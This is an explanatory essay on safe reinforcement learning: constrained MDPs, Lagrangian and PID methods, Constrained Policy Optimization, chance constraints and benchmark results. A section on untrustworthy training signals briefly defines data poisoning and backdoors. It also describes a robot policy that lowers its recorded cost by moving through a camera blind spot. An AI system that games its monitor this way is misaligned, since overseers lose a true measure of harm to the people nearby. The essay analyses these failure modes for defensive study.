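# Safe reinforcement learning and the assumption that training data is trustworthy

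## What safe reinforcement learning promises and what it takes on trust

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It tries actions, observes what follows, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning policies that score as high as possible in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters, whether during learning, deployment or both.

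*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a new product in a factory. An arm that is free to try anything may damage itself or the plant, or injure people working nearby. The discussion below uses the same example.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

At each time step t, the arm is in a state s_t, which includes its joint angles and the positions of the parts and people around it. It takes an action a_t, such as a set of motor commands. The world then moves to a new state s_{t+1} with transition probability P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), and the arm receives a reward r_t, perhaps 1 for each part it fits correctly. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, this setup is a Markov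 decision process.

The policy, written π, is the rule for choosing an action in each state. The choice may be random, so π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters.

To compare policies, a designer has to turn a stream of rewards into one number, usually by adding the rewards up with weights that shrink over time. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how fast the weights shrink. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. This discounted sum is called the return. Starting states, actions and transitions can all vary by chance, so the goal is to maximise the expected return J_r(π), which is the average return over that randomness.

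### Adding a cost

A designer could try to account for harm in the reward, for example by subtracting 100 points for each collision. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) explains why this gives little assurance. The policy may still collide if a collision lets it earn more than 100 points elsewhere, if the designer scaled the penalty badly, or if the network wrongly predicts what a collision will lead to.

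A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two quantities apart. Each step produces a reward r_t and also a cost c_t, a number that measures unsafe behaviour. The arm's cost might be 1 at every step it spends inside a zone reserved for people, and 0 otherwise. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le\kappa .$$

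Here κ is the cost limit, the largest expected total cost a policy may have and still count as safe. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest J_r among those that satisfy the inequality. If there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost and limit.

*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that the limit κ must be on the same scale as J_c, while many safe reinforcement learning tasks state it as a plain, undiscounted sum over an episode. If the arm spends a tenth of a 1,000-step episode in the forbidden zone, spread evenly, its undiscounted cost is 100, but its discounted cost with γ = 0.99 is about 10. With a limit of 25, this policy would pass on the discounted scale but fail badly on the undiscounted one.

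The theory is older than the neural networks that now use it. Eitan Altman set it out in the 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which its publisher, Routledge, describes as the study of a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay, low loss and high throughput. These objectives arise in communication networks, and Altman's survey *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* covers decisions such as which alternative route to take when no direct one is available. When the number of states is finite and the model is known, linear programming finds the optimal policy. The transition probabilities and costs are given in the problem, so nobody has to measure them. Reinforcement learning usually starts without that knowledge, so the learner cannot compute J_c exactly and estimates both sums from records of what happened.

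### Three meanings of "safe"

The inequality J_c(π) ≤ κ limits an average. People also use the word "safe" for stricter or simply different requirements. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, catalogue seven formulations and work out how they relate. Three matter most here:

- An expected-cost limit bounds the average total cost: J_c(π) ≤ κ.
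- A chance limit bounds the probability that an episode goes wrong at all: the probability that any state in the episode is unsafe must be at most δ.
- An every-step rule allows no exceptions: at each step, the cost must stay at or below a threshold with probability 1.

An example shows how much these three constraints differ. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps with no discounting, and each step the arm spends in the forbidden zone adds a cost of 1. The expected-cost limit is 1, the chance limit is 5%, and the every-step rule forbids any entry into the zone.

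| Policy | Behaviour | Expected total cost (limit 1) | Bad episodes (limit 5%) | Never enters the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 unsafe steps in 1 episode out of 100 | 0.5, passes | 1%, passes | fails |
| B | 1 unsafe step in 60 episodes out of 100 | 0.6, passes | 60%, fails | fails |
| C | 500 unsafe steps in 1 episode out of 100 | 5, fails | 1%, passes | fails |

Policy A uses only half the budget allowed by the expected-cost limit, yet in one of every hundred episodes the arm spends 50 steps among people. Policies B and C show that a policy can also meet either the expected-cost limit or the chance limit while breaking the other.

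A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode also limits the probability that the episode contains any, though the two limits are not equivalent. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities for each step, and that sum is the expected number of unsafe steps. So, as Wachi and colleagues show, an undiscounted limit of 0.05 on the expected number guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain an unsafe step. This limit is very cautious, because a policy with only 1% bad episodes would still exceed it tenfold if those episodes averaged 50 unsafe steps each. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise find that a suitable choice of cost can imply a chance limit without being equivalent to one.

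The weakness of averages is well known. *SteinGate* (2026) notes that a policy can meet its limit by balancing rare, catastrophic failures against many safe runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related systems, adds that an expected-cost constraint cannot certify any individual action, and *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the CMDP's safety guarantees as only statistical. Sometimes an average is the wrong test. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates a cumulative limit with an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. A car that uses 90% of its battery on an average trip meets that limit on average but will still run out on some longer trips.

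The driver wants the total cost to stay within budget on every trip. Wachi and colleagues show that this requirement can be rewritten as a rule for each step, that no step may cost more than what remains of the budget after subtracting the costs of earlier steps. (With discounting, the remaining budget is also divided by γ after each step.) The threshold changes from step to step, but the rule can be checked one action at a time.

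Objections to averages go back at least to Heger's *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (1994), which warned that expected value can be a treacherous criterion for decisions. García and Fernández reproduce one of Heger's examples, in which two policies have expected returns of 311 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ. A learner that considers only averages picks the first, even though its return can be as low as 44 + 2γ. The second never returns less than 310 + 2γ, so the learner risks a return 266 points lower for an average gain of one point.

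Heger's remedy was a learning algorithm that minimises the worst-case total cost, but García and Fernández cite a 2003 test by Gaskett in which the method proved extremely pessimistic. Wachi and colleagues similarly note that requiring constraints to hold with probability 1 usually means giving up some reward. They also give a practical reason why the expected-cost limit is so popular. It has the same mathematical form as the expected return, so algorithms that estimate and improve one can handle the other with little change. I suspect the limit dominates more because it is convenient than because researchers believe average harm is the right thing to limit.

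### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

A safety limit can apply to the finished policy or to every policy tried during training, and a method may meet the limit in one case but not the other. A robot arm that ends up careful may have hit several people while it was learning. This matters if the arm trains in a factory rather than a simulator.

Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim for safety only once training has converged from those that try to guarantee it during training as well. The first group usually limits a cumulative cost, while the second typically uses rules that apply at every step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses the stricter case, in which constraints must hold with probability 1 even during training, and names planetary exploration and healthcare as settings that call for it. Constrained Policy Optimization, the algorithm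 of Achiam and colleagues, is one exception to the pattern, since it limits a cumulative cost but still bounds the possible violation at each update.

Offline safe reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset without further interaction with the environment, so training itself cannot hurt anyone. But the policy will eventually act, and everything it has learned about danger came from that dataset.

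Mestres and colleagues, at Caltech, give a recent guarantee for the learning phase. If the initial policy is safe, then with high probability the constraint violation stays below a fixed bound throughout a given number of updates. If the initial policy is unsafe, the violation shrinks towards that level. The bound depends on sampling error, which vanishes as the number of trial runs per update grows, and on the bias, or systematic error, of the estimates, which does not. Mestres and colleagues have in mind bias from the approximations that popular algorithms make. Bias from a sensor that always reads low would enter the bound in the same way, and more runs would not reduce it.

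### What training takes as given

Everything training learns about the world reaches it through some channel. For the robot arm, the channels are these:

- Observations. Cameras and joint sensors supply a picture of the state, which may be incomplete. If a person stands behind a pillar, the recorded state contains no person.
- Actions carried out. The command that the policy issues may differ from the movement that follows, because a motor slips or because a shield, a separate component that checks each proposed action, replaces it. Bista stresses that the learner must then train on the action that the arm carried out. Otherwise it credits the outcome to a movement that never happened.
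- Transitions. The records show which state followed which. In a simulator, these successions come from the simulator's physics and not from the factory's.
- Rewards. Some device, program or person decides that a part fits correctly.
- Costs. Some device, program or person also decides that a step was unsafe.
- Stored datasets. Offline training receives all of the above secondhand, from logs that someone else may have collected, filtered and labelled. Bista names missing safety labels as one way that such training can produce an unsafe policy.
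- Pretrained parts. The system may include a vision network, a learned cost function or a world model (a network that predicts the consequences of actions), each trained earlier on other data.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can lead to the same reward prediction but differ in a detail that determines which action is safe. Training a component to predict how many parts a robot arm will fit does little to make it track where people's hands are. If the component discards that information, a policy that relies on the component cannot recover the information.

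Any of these channels can carry false information, and there are three broad ways this happens.

An attacker may falsify the training data. Poisoning means altering or adding data so that the learned policy changes. A backdoor is behaviour implanted during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

A fault may make the training data wrong without anyone intending it. Wang and colleagues list incomplete data, partial observability, biased models and unsuitable objectives among the causes. In their hypothetical example, a robot approaches a partly hidden obstacle and its internal state loses track of the obstacle. The model then predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. An unsuitable objective can make the cost wrong even when the sensors work perfectly, for example if the designer counts time in the forbidden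 zone but not the force of an impact.

The policy may also influence its own training signal. If the arm's camera has a blind spot, movements through it produce no recorded cost, so training favours them even without any intent to deceive. Learned models can cause a similar problem. Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, and Bista warns that model error can create a false appearance of safety.

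### True cost and recorded cost

Write c_t for the true cost of a step, what the behaviour costs in the world, and ĉ_t for the recorded cost, the number that training receives. For a given policy the two totals differ by the accumulated error:

$$J_{c}(\pi)=J_{\hat c}(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(c_t-\hat c_t)\Big].$$

Training enforces a limit on the total recorded cost, J_ĉ(π) ≤ κ, but the designer cares about the true cost, J_c(π). A guarantee about recorded cost is therefore a guarantee about true cost only if the two agree, or if someone can bound the difference between them by other means.

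Monitoring errors can hide violations of the cost limit κ, even when the error at each step is small. If a monitor misses half of all unsafe steps at random, a policy whose recorded cost is exactly κ has a true cost of 2κ. If the monitor instead understates the cost of every step by 0.01, then with γ = 0.99 the discounted errors add up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, which is the entire limit when κ = 1.

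The formula also assumes that both averages are taken over the trajectories the policy will produce in the world. This can be false even when every cost is correct. A simulator with too much friction may record every collision correctly, but a policy can pass its safety test because the robot arm stops in time there, and still cause collisions on the factory floor.

When the policy can influence its own signal, the error term depends on π rather than being a fixed property of the sensor, and training searches over π. The arm can lower its recorded cost by staying away from people or by approaching them through the blind spot, and either satisfies the inequality. If the route through the blind spot is quicker, it also earns more reward, so training will tend to find that policy.

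## Enforcing a cost limit during training

There are two main ways to enforce J_c(π) ≤ κ while a policy learns. One penalizes cost and adjusts the size of the penalty until the policy meets the limit. The other restricts each policy update so that the predicted cost stays under the limit. A small example, which assumes that every recorded cost is true, shows what either method has to find.

### A robot with two routes

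A delivery robot makes the same trip many times. The short route earns a reward of 10 but has a cost of 1, because it crosses an area where people work. The long route earns 6 and has a cost of 0. The limit κ is an average cost of 0.2 per trip. The robot makes one decision per trip, so discounting has no effect.

The policy is a single number p, the probability of taking the short route. The expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p, and the expected cost is p. Reward rises with p, so the best p is the highest value the cost limit allows, 0.2. The robot then takes the short route on 20% of trips and earns an average reward of 6.8.

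Suppose the designer drops the limit and instead subtracts a penalty λ, the Lagrange multiplier, from the reward for each unit of cost. The short route is then worth 10 − λ and the long route 6. Below λ = 4 the robot should always take the short route, and above λ = 4 it should always take the long one. At λ = 4 the routes are worth the same, so this is the only penalty at which a 20% mix can be optimal. It also equals the reward gained per unit of additional permitted cost, since raising the limit by 0.1 lets p rise by 0.1, which adds 0.4 to the reward.

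A fixed penalty of 4 per unit of cost would not solve the problem, because every value of p then scores equally well. A slightly lower penalty leads to a cost five times the limit, and a slightly higher one leaves the allowance unused. Achiam and colleagues found similar sensitivity to the penalty with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle. The robot incurred very high costs with a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost, and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

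### Strong duality and Slater's condition

The Lagrangian combines reward, cost and price in one objective:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-\kappa\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

Lagrangian methods look for the price that makes the best achievable value of L as small as possible:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;L(\pi,\lambda).$$

Strong duality means this value equals the best reward in the original constrained problem. In the robot example, L is 10 − 0.8λ for a policy that always takes the short route and 6 + 0.2λ for one that always takes the long route. The larger of these two numbers is smallest at λ = 4, where both equal 6.8. The best policy within the limit also has a reward of 6.8, so strong duality holds.

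For a CMDP with bounded rewards and costs, strong duality holds if policies may randomise freely and at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below κ. The second requirement is Slater's condition. The robot example meets it because always taking the long route has a cost of 0, below the limit of 0.2.

If a robot tosses a coin before each episode to choose between two policies, its expected reward and expected cost are the averages of theirs. Randomising therefore makes the achievable pairs of cost and reward a convex set, so the best achievable reward is a concave function of the cost limit. The right multiplier λ is the slope of that function at κ. Slater's condition keeps the slope finite. If a policy earns reward R at a cost c below κ, the multiplier can be at most (best reward − R) / (κ − c). For the robot, this bound is (6.8 − 6) / (0.2 − 0) = 4, which is also the exact value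 of λ.

Strong duality can fail when policies cannot randomise freely. If the robot must use the same route on every trip, its best option within the limit is the long route, with a reward of 6. The dual problem still gives 6.8, and no Lagrange multiplier closes the gap. Neural networks raise a similar problem, because a given network may not be able to represent every mixture of policies. Gradient-based training can also stop at a local optimum.

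Slater's condition fails when costs cannot be negative and the limit is 0, because no policy can then have a cost below the limit. Some papers prove strong duality only for part of their algorithm. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) proves it for one step of its method, assuming that some choice of action probabilities close to the current policy meets the limit.

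### The Lagrangian method step by step

Nobody knows the right price in advance, so Lagrangian methods learn it along with the policy. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for some episodes, record rewards and costs, and average the total cost per episode to estimate J_c(π).
2. Estimate two advantages for each recorded action. The reward advantage A_r(s, a) is how much more reward follows from action a in state s than from the policy's average behaviour there. The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is the same for cost.
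3. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using A_r − λA_c in place of A_r.
4. Update the price with λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − κ)), where α is a learning rate. The price rises when the measured cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

Most of the methods are named after the algorithm they use in step 3. PPO-Lagrangian uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which clips each update so that the policy cannot change too much at once. TRPO-Lagrangian uses trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which sets an explicit bound on the change. Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor introduced in 2018, uses a plain policy gradient and a slowly changing penalty weight. According to *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025), RCPO converges to a locally optimal policy within the limit only under extra assumptions, such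 as that every local optimum meets the limit.

*Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the safe reinforcement learning library SafePO, gives an example with κ = 25, an initial λ of 0.001, α = 0.035 and a measured cost of 50. With these values, the formula above raises λ to 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876 in one update. The library then divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ, so reward gets 53% of the weight and cost 47%. Without this division, a large λ would also make the policy updates very large.

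Convergence proofs need the parts of the system to learn at different speeds. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey, gives the conditions for a related method with a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state. The networks that estimate future reward and cost must learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. Every learning rate must also shrink over time so that its sum is infinite but the sum of its squares is finite. Achiam and colleagues used a constant α in their own comparison, which breaks this rule.

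### Why the price oscillates

The robot example shows that the policy can exceed the cost limit while λ is being learned. Suppose that λ starts at 0, α is 0.1, and the policy always takes whichever route is better at the current λ. At first the robot takes the short route every time, so each update adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08 to λ. It takes 50 updates for λ to reach 4, and until then the cost is five times the limit.

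The robot then switches to the long route, and each update lowers the penalty weight by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. After four updates the weight is low enough for the short route to score higher again, and one update on the short route raises it back up. The cycle repeats every five updates. Averaged over the cycle, the robot takes the short route 20% of the time, as it should. But each individual policy takes it either always or never, so the robot will do one or the other whenever training stops.

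A neural network changes more gradually, but that does not remove the cycle. Suppose that p changes at a rate η(4 − λ) and λ at a rate α(p − 0.2). Combining the two gives

$$\ddot p=-\eta\alpha\,(p-0.2),$$

which is the equation of a spring without friction. (It ignores the fact that p must stay between 0 and 1.) The policy swings around 20% and never settles.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the delay using control theory. The Lagrange multiplier is its starting value plus α times the sum of all past violations, which engineers call integral control. It keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. It starts to fall only after the cost is below the limit, and by then it is too high.

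This is why a Lagrangian method can break the limit for much of training and still end up within it. Achiam and colleagues point out that only the converged policy is guaranteed to meet the limit. In one of their runs, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then spiked because the Lagrange multiplier could not rise quickly enough to match the new behaviour. In simpler tasks, they also tried starting the multiplier at 1,000, which prevented violations but greatly reduced reward.

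The *Lagrangian Methods* page in the documentation for OmniSafe, another library, describes the same trade-off for both the initial value of the Lagrange multiplier λ and its learning rate. High values can reduce reward, and low values can lead to violations of the cost limit. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) found that results were highly sensitive to λ across eight tasks.

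One remedy is to let the price depend on more than the sum of past violations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, used a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in engineering. With e = J_c(π) − κ for the current violation, the price is

$$\lambda=\max\Big(0,\;K_p\,e+K_i\!\int\! e\,dt+K_d\,\dot e\Big).$$

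The proportional term K_p e responds to the current violation, and the derivative term K_d ė increases the penalty while the cost is still rising. In the robot example, adding the proportional term changes the spring equation to p̈ = −η(K_p ṗ + K_i(p − 0.2)). The new term acts as friction, so the swings die out.

A PID method gives the designer three gains to tune instead of one learning rate, a drawback that *CSPO* (2026) notes. Tuning gets harder with several kinds of cost. *LOCU* (2026) tested a PID method with several limits and got relatively stable results only in a narrow range of settings, such as K_i = 0.001.

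Zhang and colleagues estimate how the cost is drifting and correct for it, and they gradually lower the target from the initial cost to κ. They present the method as a way to avoid hand-tuning, but it is still sensitive to some of its settings. On one task, raising one gain from 0.01 to 1 increased the violation rate during training from 20% to 70%.

The oscillation gets worse when limits apply in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to set a different Lagrange multiplier (the weight on the safety penalty) in each state, and finds that such a network aggravates the oscillation. One reason is that a high multiplier near a hazard can also raise the multiplier in safe states nearby.

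### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, checks the limit before each policy update instead of waiting for a price to catch up. Ideally, the algorithm would measure the reward and cost of every candidate policy and pick the best one within the limit. That would mean running every candidate, so CPO predicts both quantities from data that the current policy π_k has already collected. The update is

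$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le\kappa,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta .$$

The expression to maximise, called the surrogate objective, estimates how good the new policy's actions would be in states drawn from d^{π_k}, the discounted distribution of states that the current policy visits. The cost constraint uses the same states to predict the change in cost, then adds it to the current policy's cost. Both predictions ignore that a new policy will visit different states, so they are accurate only for small changes to the policy.

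The last condition keeps the change small. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D_KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the bar means an average over states. Policies within δ of the current one form the trust region. (This δ has nothing to do with the probability δ in a chance limit.)

Even this problem is too hard to solve exactly for a large network, so CPO simplifies it again. Let Δθ be the change in the network's parameters, g and b the gradients of the predicted reward and cost, and H the matrix that describes how the KL divergence curves around the current policy. CPO then solves

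$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\;g^{\top}\Delta\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)-\kappa+b^{\top}\Delta\theta\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta\le\delta .$$

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) treats the cost constraint as linear in the policy parameters. Solving the resulting problem gives a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint. CPO recomputes this multiplier at each update, so the multiplier does not accumulate past violations. CPO then uses sampled estimates to check the proposed step and shrinks it if the check fails. If no step inside the trust region can meet the cost limit, CPO ignores reward and takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.

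The two-route robot shows both modes. With δ = 0.01, a policy that initially takes the short route on 10% of trips moves to about 14%, then 19%, and then stops at 20%. A policy that starts at 60% needs five recovery steps to fall to about 25% and reaches 20% on the sixth. CPO therefore does not prevent violations if training starts from a policy that is over the limit.

Recovery steps can also keep a policy from improving. Wagner and colleagues give an example in which the policy earns reward only by entering a second state, where one action is safe and another may incur a cost. An untrained policy sometimes chooses the dangerous action, so entering looks costly. With a limit of 0, CPO never increases the probability of entering, even though a policy that enters and then acts safely would earn more reward at no cost.

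### How much the CPO bound guarantees

If the current policy's update problem has a solution and CPO solves it exactly, Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;\kappa+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \varepsilon=\max_s\Big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{k+1}}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\Big| .$$

For each state, the cost advantage is averaged over the actions that the new policy would choose there, and ε is the largest of these averages in absolute value. It measures how much the new policy's first action could change future cost in the worst state.

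With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the second term is √0.02 × 0.99 / 0.01², or about 1,400. A usual limit in Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, is 25, though the two numbers are not quite on the same scale because benchmark limits usually apply to undiscounted totals. If no step can cost more than 1, the discounted cost of any policy is at most 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound permits more cost than any policy could incur.

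Smaller steps would tighten the bound, but reducing the second term to 1 with the same γ and ε would require δ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹, about two million times smaller. The value of ε also shrinks as the policies get closer, and 1 may be pessimistic, but with the original δ, ε would have to be about 0.0007 for the second term to be 1. Because ε is a maximum over all states, including ones that the policy has never visited, nobody can measure it from a batch of episodes.

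In their proof, Achiam and colleagues also assume that they have samples from the states the current policy visits. The bound uses the exact cost J_c(π_k) and exact advantages, but the working algorithm estimates both from a finite batch. If the batch comes from an older policy or contains false costs, the update constrains a different quantity and the theorem does not bound the true cost.

Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin to compensate for approximation errors. They train a model to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and add this probability to the cost. In their tests, the margin almost completely made up for the errors. CPO also followed its limit closely, while a Lagrangian method with the same kind of policy update often overshot or undershot it.

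### How well the methods keep their limits

Later benchmarks were less favourable to CPO. In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, in which three simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Safety Gym depended on software that lost support after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt it with more robots and tasks, and was released alongside the SafePO library.

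Ji and colleagues compared their versions of the algorithms with OpenAI's original code. The table shows average costs on four navigation tasks as multiples of the limit of 25, so a value above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Method | OpenAI's code | SafePO |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.7 | 0.9 |

CPO is the only one of the three with a guarantee for each update, but it had the highest costs in both libraries. Its cost was also nearly twice as high in one version as in the other, because of implementation details that the theorems don't cover.

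Ji and colleagues also ran the SafePO algorithms on 20 navigation tasks and 6 velocity tasks, in which a robot must move forward without going too fast. The table below shows the number of tasks on which each method finished over the cost limit. The last two columns are averages over the navigation tasks, with reward as a share of what PPO earns without a cost limit.

| Method | Navigation tasks over limit (of 20) | Velocity tasks over limit (of 6) | Cost (limit = 1) | Reward (PPO = 1) |
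|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 12 | 2 | 1.23 | 0.64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 11 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| RCPO | 13 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.78 |
| CPO | 12 | 0 | 1.32 | 0.67 |

Most methods stayed within the cost limit on velocity tasks, which have little randomness. On navigation tasks, where goals move to random places, every method except PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit more often than not. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within it more often but earned low reward. RCPO's average reward is misleadingly high because it earned 5.3 times as much as PPO on one task.

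These figures describe the end of training. During training, Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian spent more time far above and far below the limit than CPO, and that a PID controller reduced the time far above it. Zhang and colleagues measured violation rates over whole training runs, with PPO as the underlying algorithm. In a task where a car pushes a box, the rate was 68% for the plain Lagrangian method, 62% with PID and 42% with their method. In a task where a racing car drives to goals, the rates were 81%, 72% and 47%. Even the lowest of these rates would be hard to accept on a real robot near people.

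Stricter limits are even harder to enforce. Wagner and colleagues set the limit to 0 and trained each method five times, for 20 million steps per run, on the hardest versions of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The table shows the results for a simple robot that must reach a series of goals.

| Method | Reward | Cost per episode (limit 0) | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
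| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 17 | 79% |
| RCPO | 0.0 | 12 | 85% |
| PID Lagrangian | −2.3 | 17 | 81% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |

No method came close to zero cost. CPO was the safest here, but its reward was negative, as one would expect if it spent much of training in recovery steps. In the Lagrangian methods, the measured cost can never be below a limit of 0, so λ can never decrease and its starting value matters a great deal.

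Wagner and colleagues' SB-TRPO avoids separate recovery steps. It computes the largest cost reduction available inside the trust region, requires each update to achieve 75% of it, and increases reward as far as that requirement allows. This produced useful behaviour, but almost a third of episodes still contained a violation. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy gradients limit the performance of every method on the harder tasks.

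The older methods were also tested with a limit of 15. On easier tasks, their policies used up the extra allowance without earning much more reward.

Small cost limits make training difficult even in simple settings. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on six small tasks with a limit of 0.5. CPO learned a good policy roughly within the limit on two of them, though slowly. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge on any of the six. On at least the two tasks where CPO learned a good policy, this was probably because PPO-Lagrangian's Lagrange multiplier changed too slowly.

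### Limiting the chance of a bad episode

All of these methods limit an average or try to drive it to zero. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) instead limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds κ. Counting the episodes that exceed κ gives little to learn from when the permitted probability is low. At 2%, a batch of 100 episodes has only about two.

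Their algorithm, Canary, uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost of all episodes instead. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution with these values and a mean below κ,

$$\Pr(\text{cost}\ge\kappa)\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\kappa-\mu)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is at most 0.02 only if the mean cost is at least seven standard deviations below the limit. If κ = 100 and σ = 10, the mean cost must be 30 or less. Assuming a normal distribution would permit a mean of about 79, but Tangri and Calliess found that this assumption understated the actual violation rate by a factor of 30,000 on one task and two million on another.

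The experiments compared Canary with a version of CPO that counts episodes exceeding the cost limit. The permitted probability of exceeding the limit was 2%, and there were 30 runs per task. A run counted as safe if at most 2% of episodes in the second half of training exceeded the limit.

| Task | Safe runs, CPO | Safe runs, Canary | Reward, CPO | Reward, Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt (run on a limited battery) | 0% | 100% | 203 | 81 |
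| PointGoal (reach goals, avoid hazards) | 0% | 87% | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| IcyLake (cross a grid, avoid ice) | 7% | 87% | 0.96 | 0.67 |

CPO exceeded the cost limit by a small margin, with average violation rates between 3% and 6%. Canary was much more reliable but earned 30% to 67% less reward than CPO. Another version of CPO, which limits the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes, matched Canary's 87% reliability on PointGoal and earned a reward of 6.4, but was less reliable on the other two tasks.

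Much of Canary's success comes from Cantelli's inequality being conservative. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run ended with Cantelli's condition violated, yet most were still within 2%. Tangri and Calliess also extend CPO's violation bound to their method. The extended bound has the same weaknesses as the original, since it grows without limit as γ approaches 1 and doesn't account for estimation error.

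### Choosing a method

If training happens in a simulator and only the final policy matters, PPO-Lagrangian is a reasonable first choice. It requires few changes to ordinary PPO, and it broke the limit on the fewest navigation tasks in the comparison by Ji and colleagues. If the cost swings around the limit, adding a proportional term is a better first response than raising the learning rate of λ, because it damps the swings. Tuning will probably take longer when there are several limits.

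If violations during training could hurt someone, training should start from a policy that already meets the limit and proceed in small steps, as CPO does. The limit used in training should also be lower than the real one. CPO's average cost on navigation tasks was 32% over the limit, so a margin of 10% would probably be too small. CPO's theorem does not remove the need for this margin at ordinary settings.

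When trials are hard to run, it helps to reuse old data. Liu and colleagues' method finds the action probabilities that would give the most reward while staying within the cost limit and close to the current policy, then trains the network to copy them. They report needing up to 1,000 times less data than methods that discard data after each update. But with reuse, an incorrect cost record can influence many updates instead of one.

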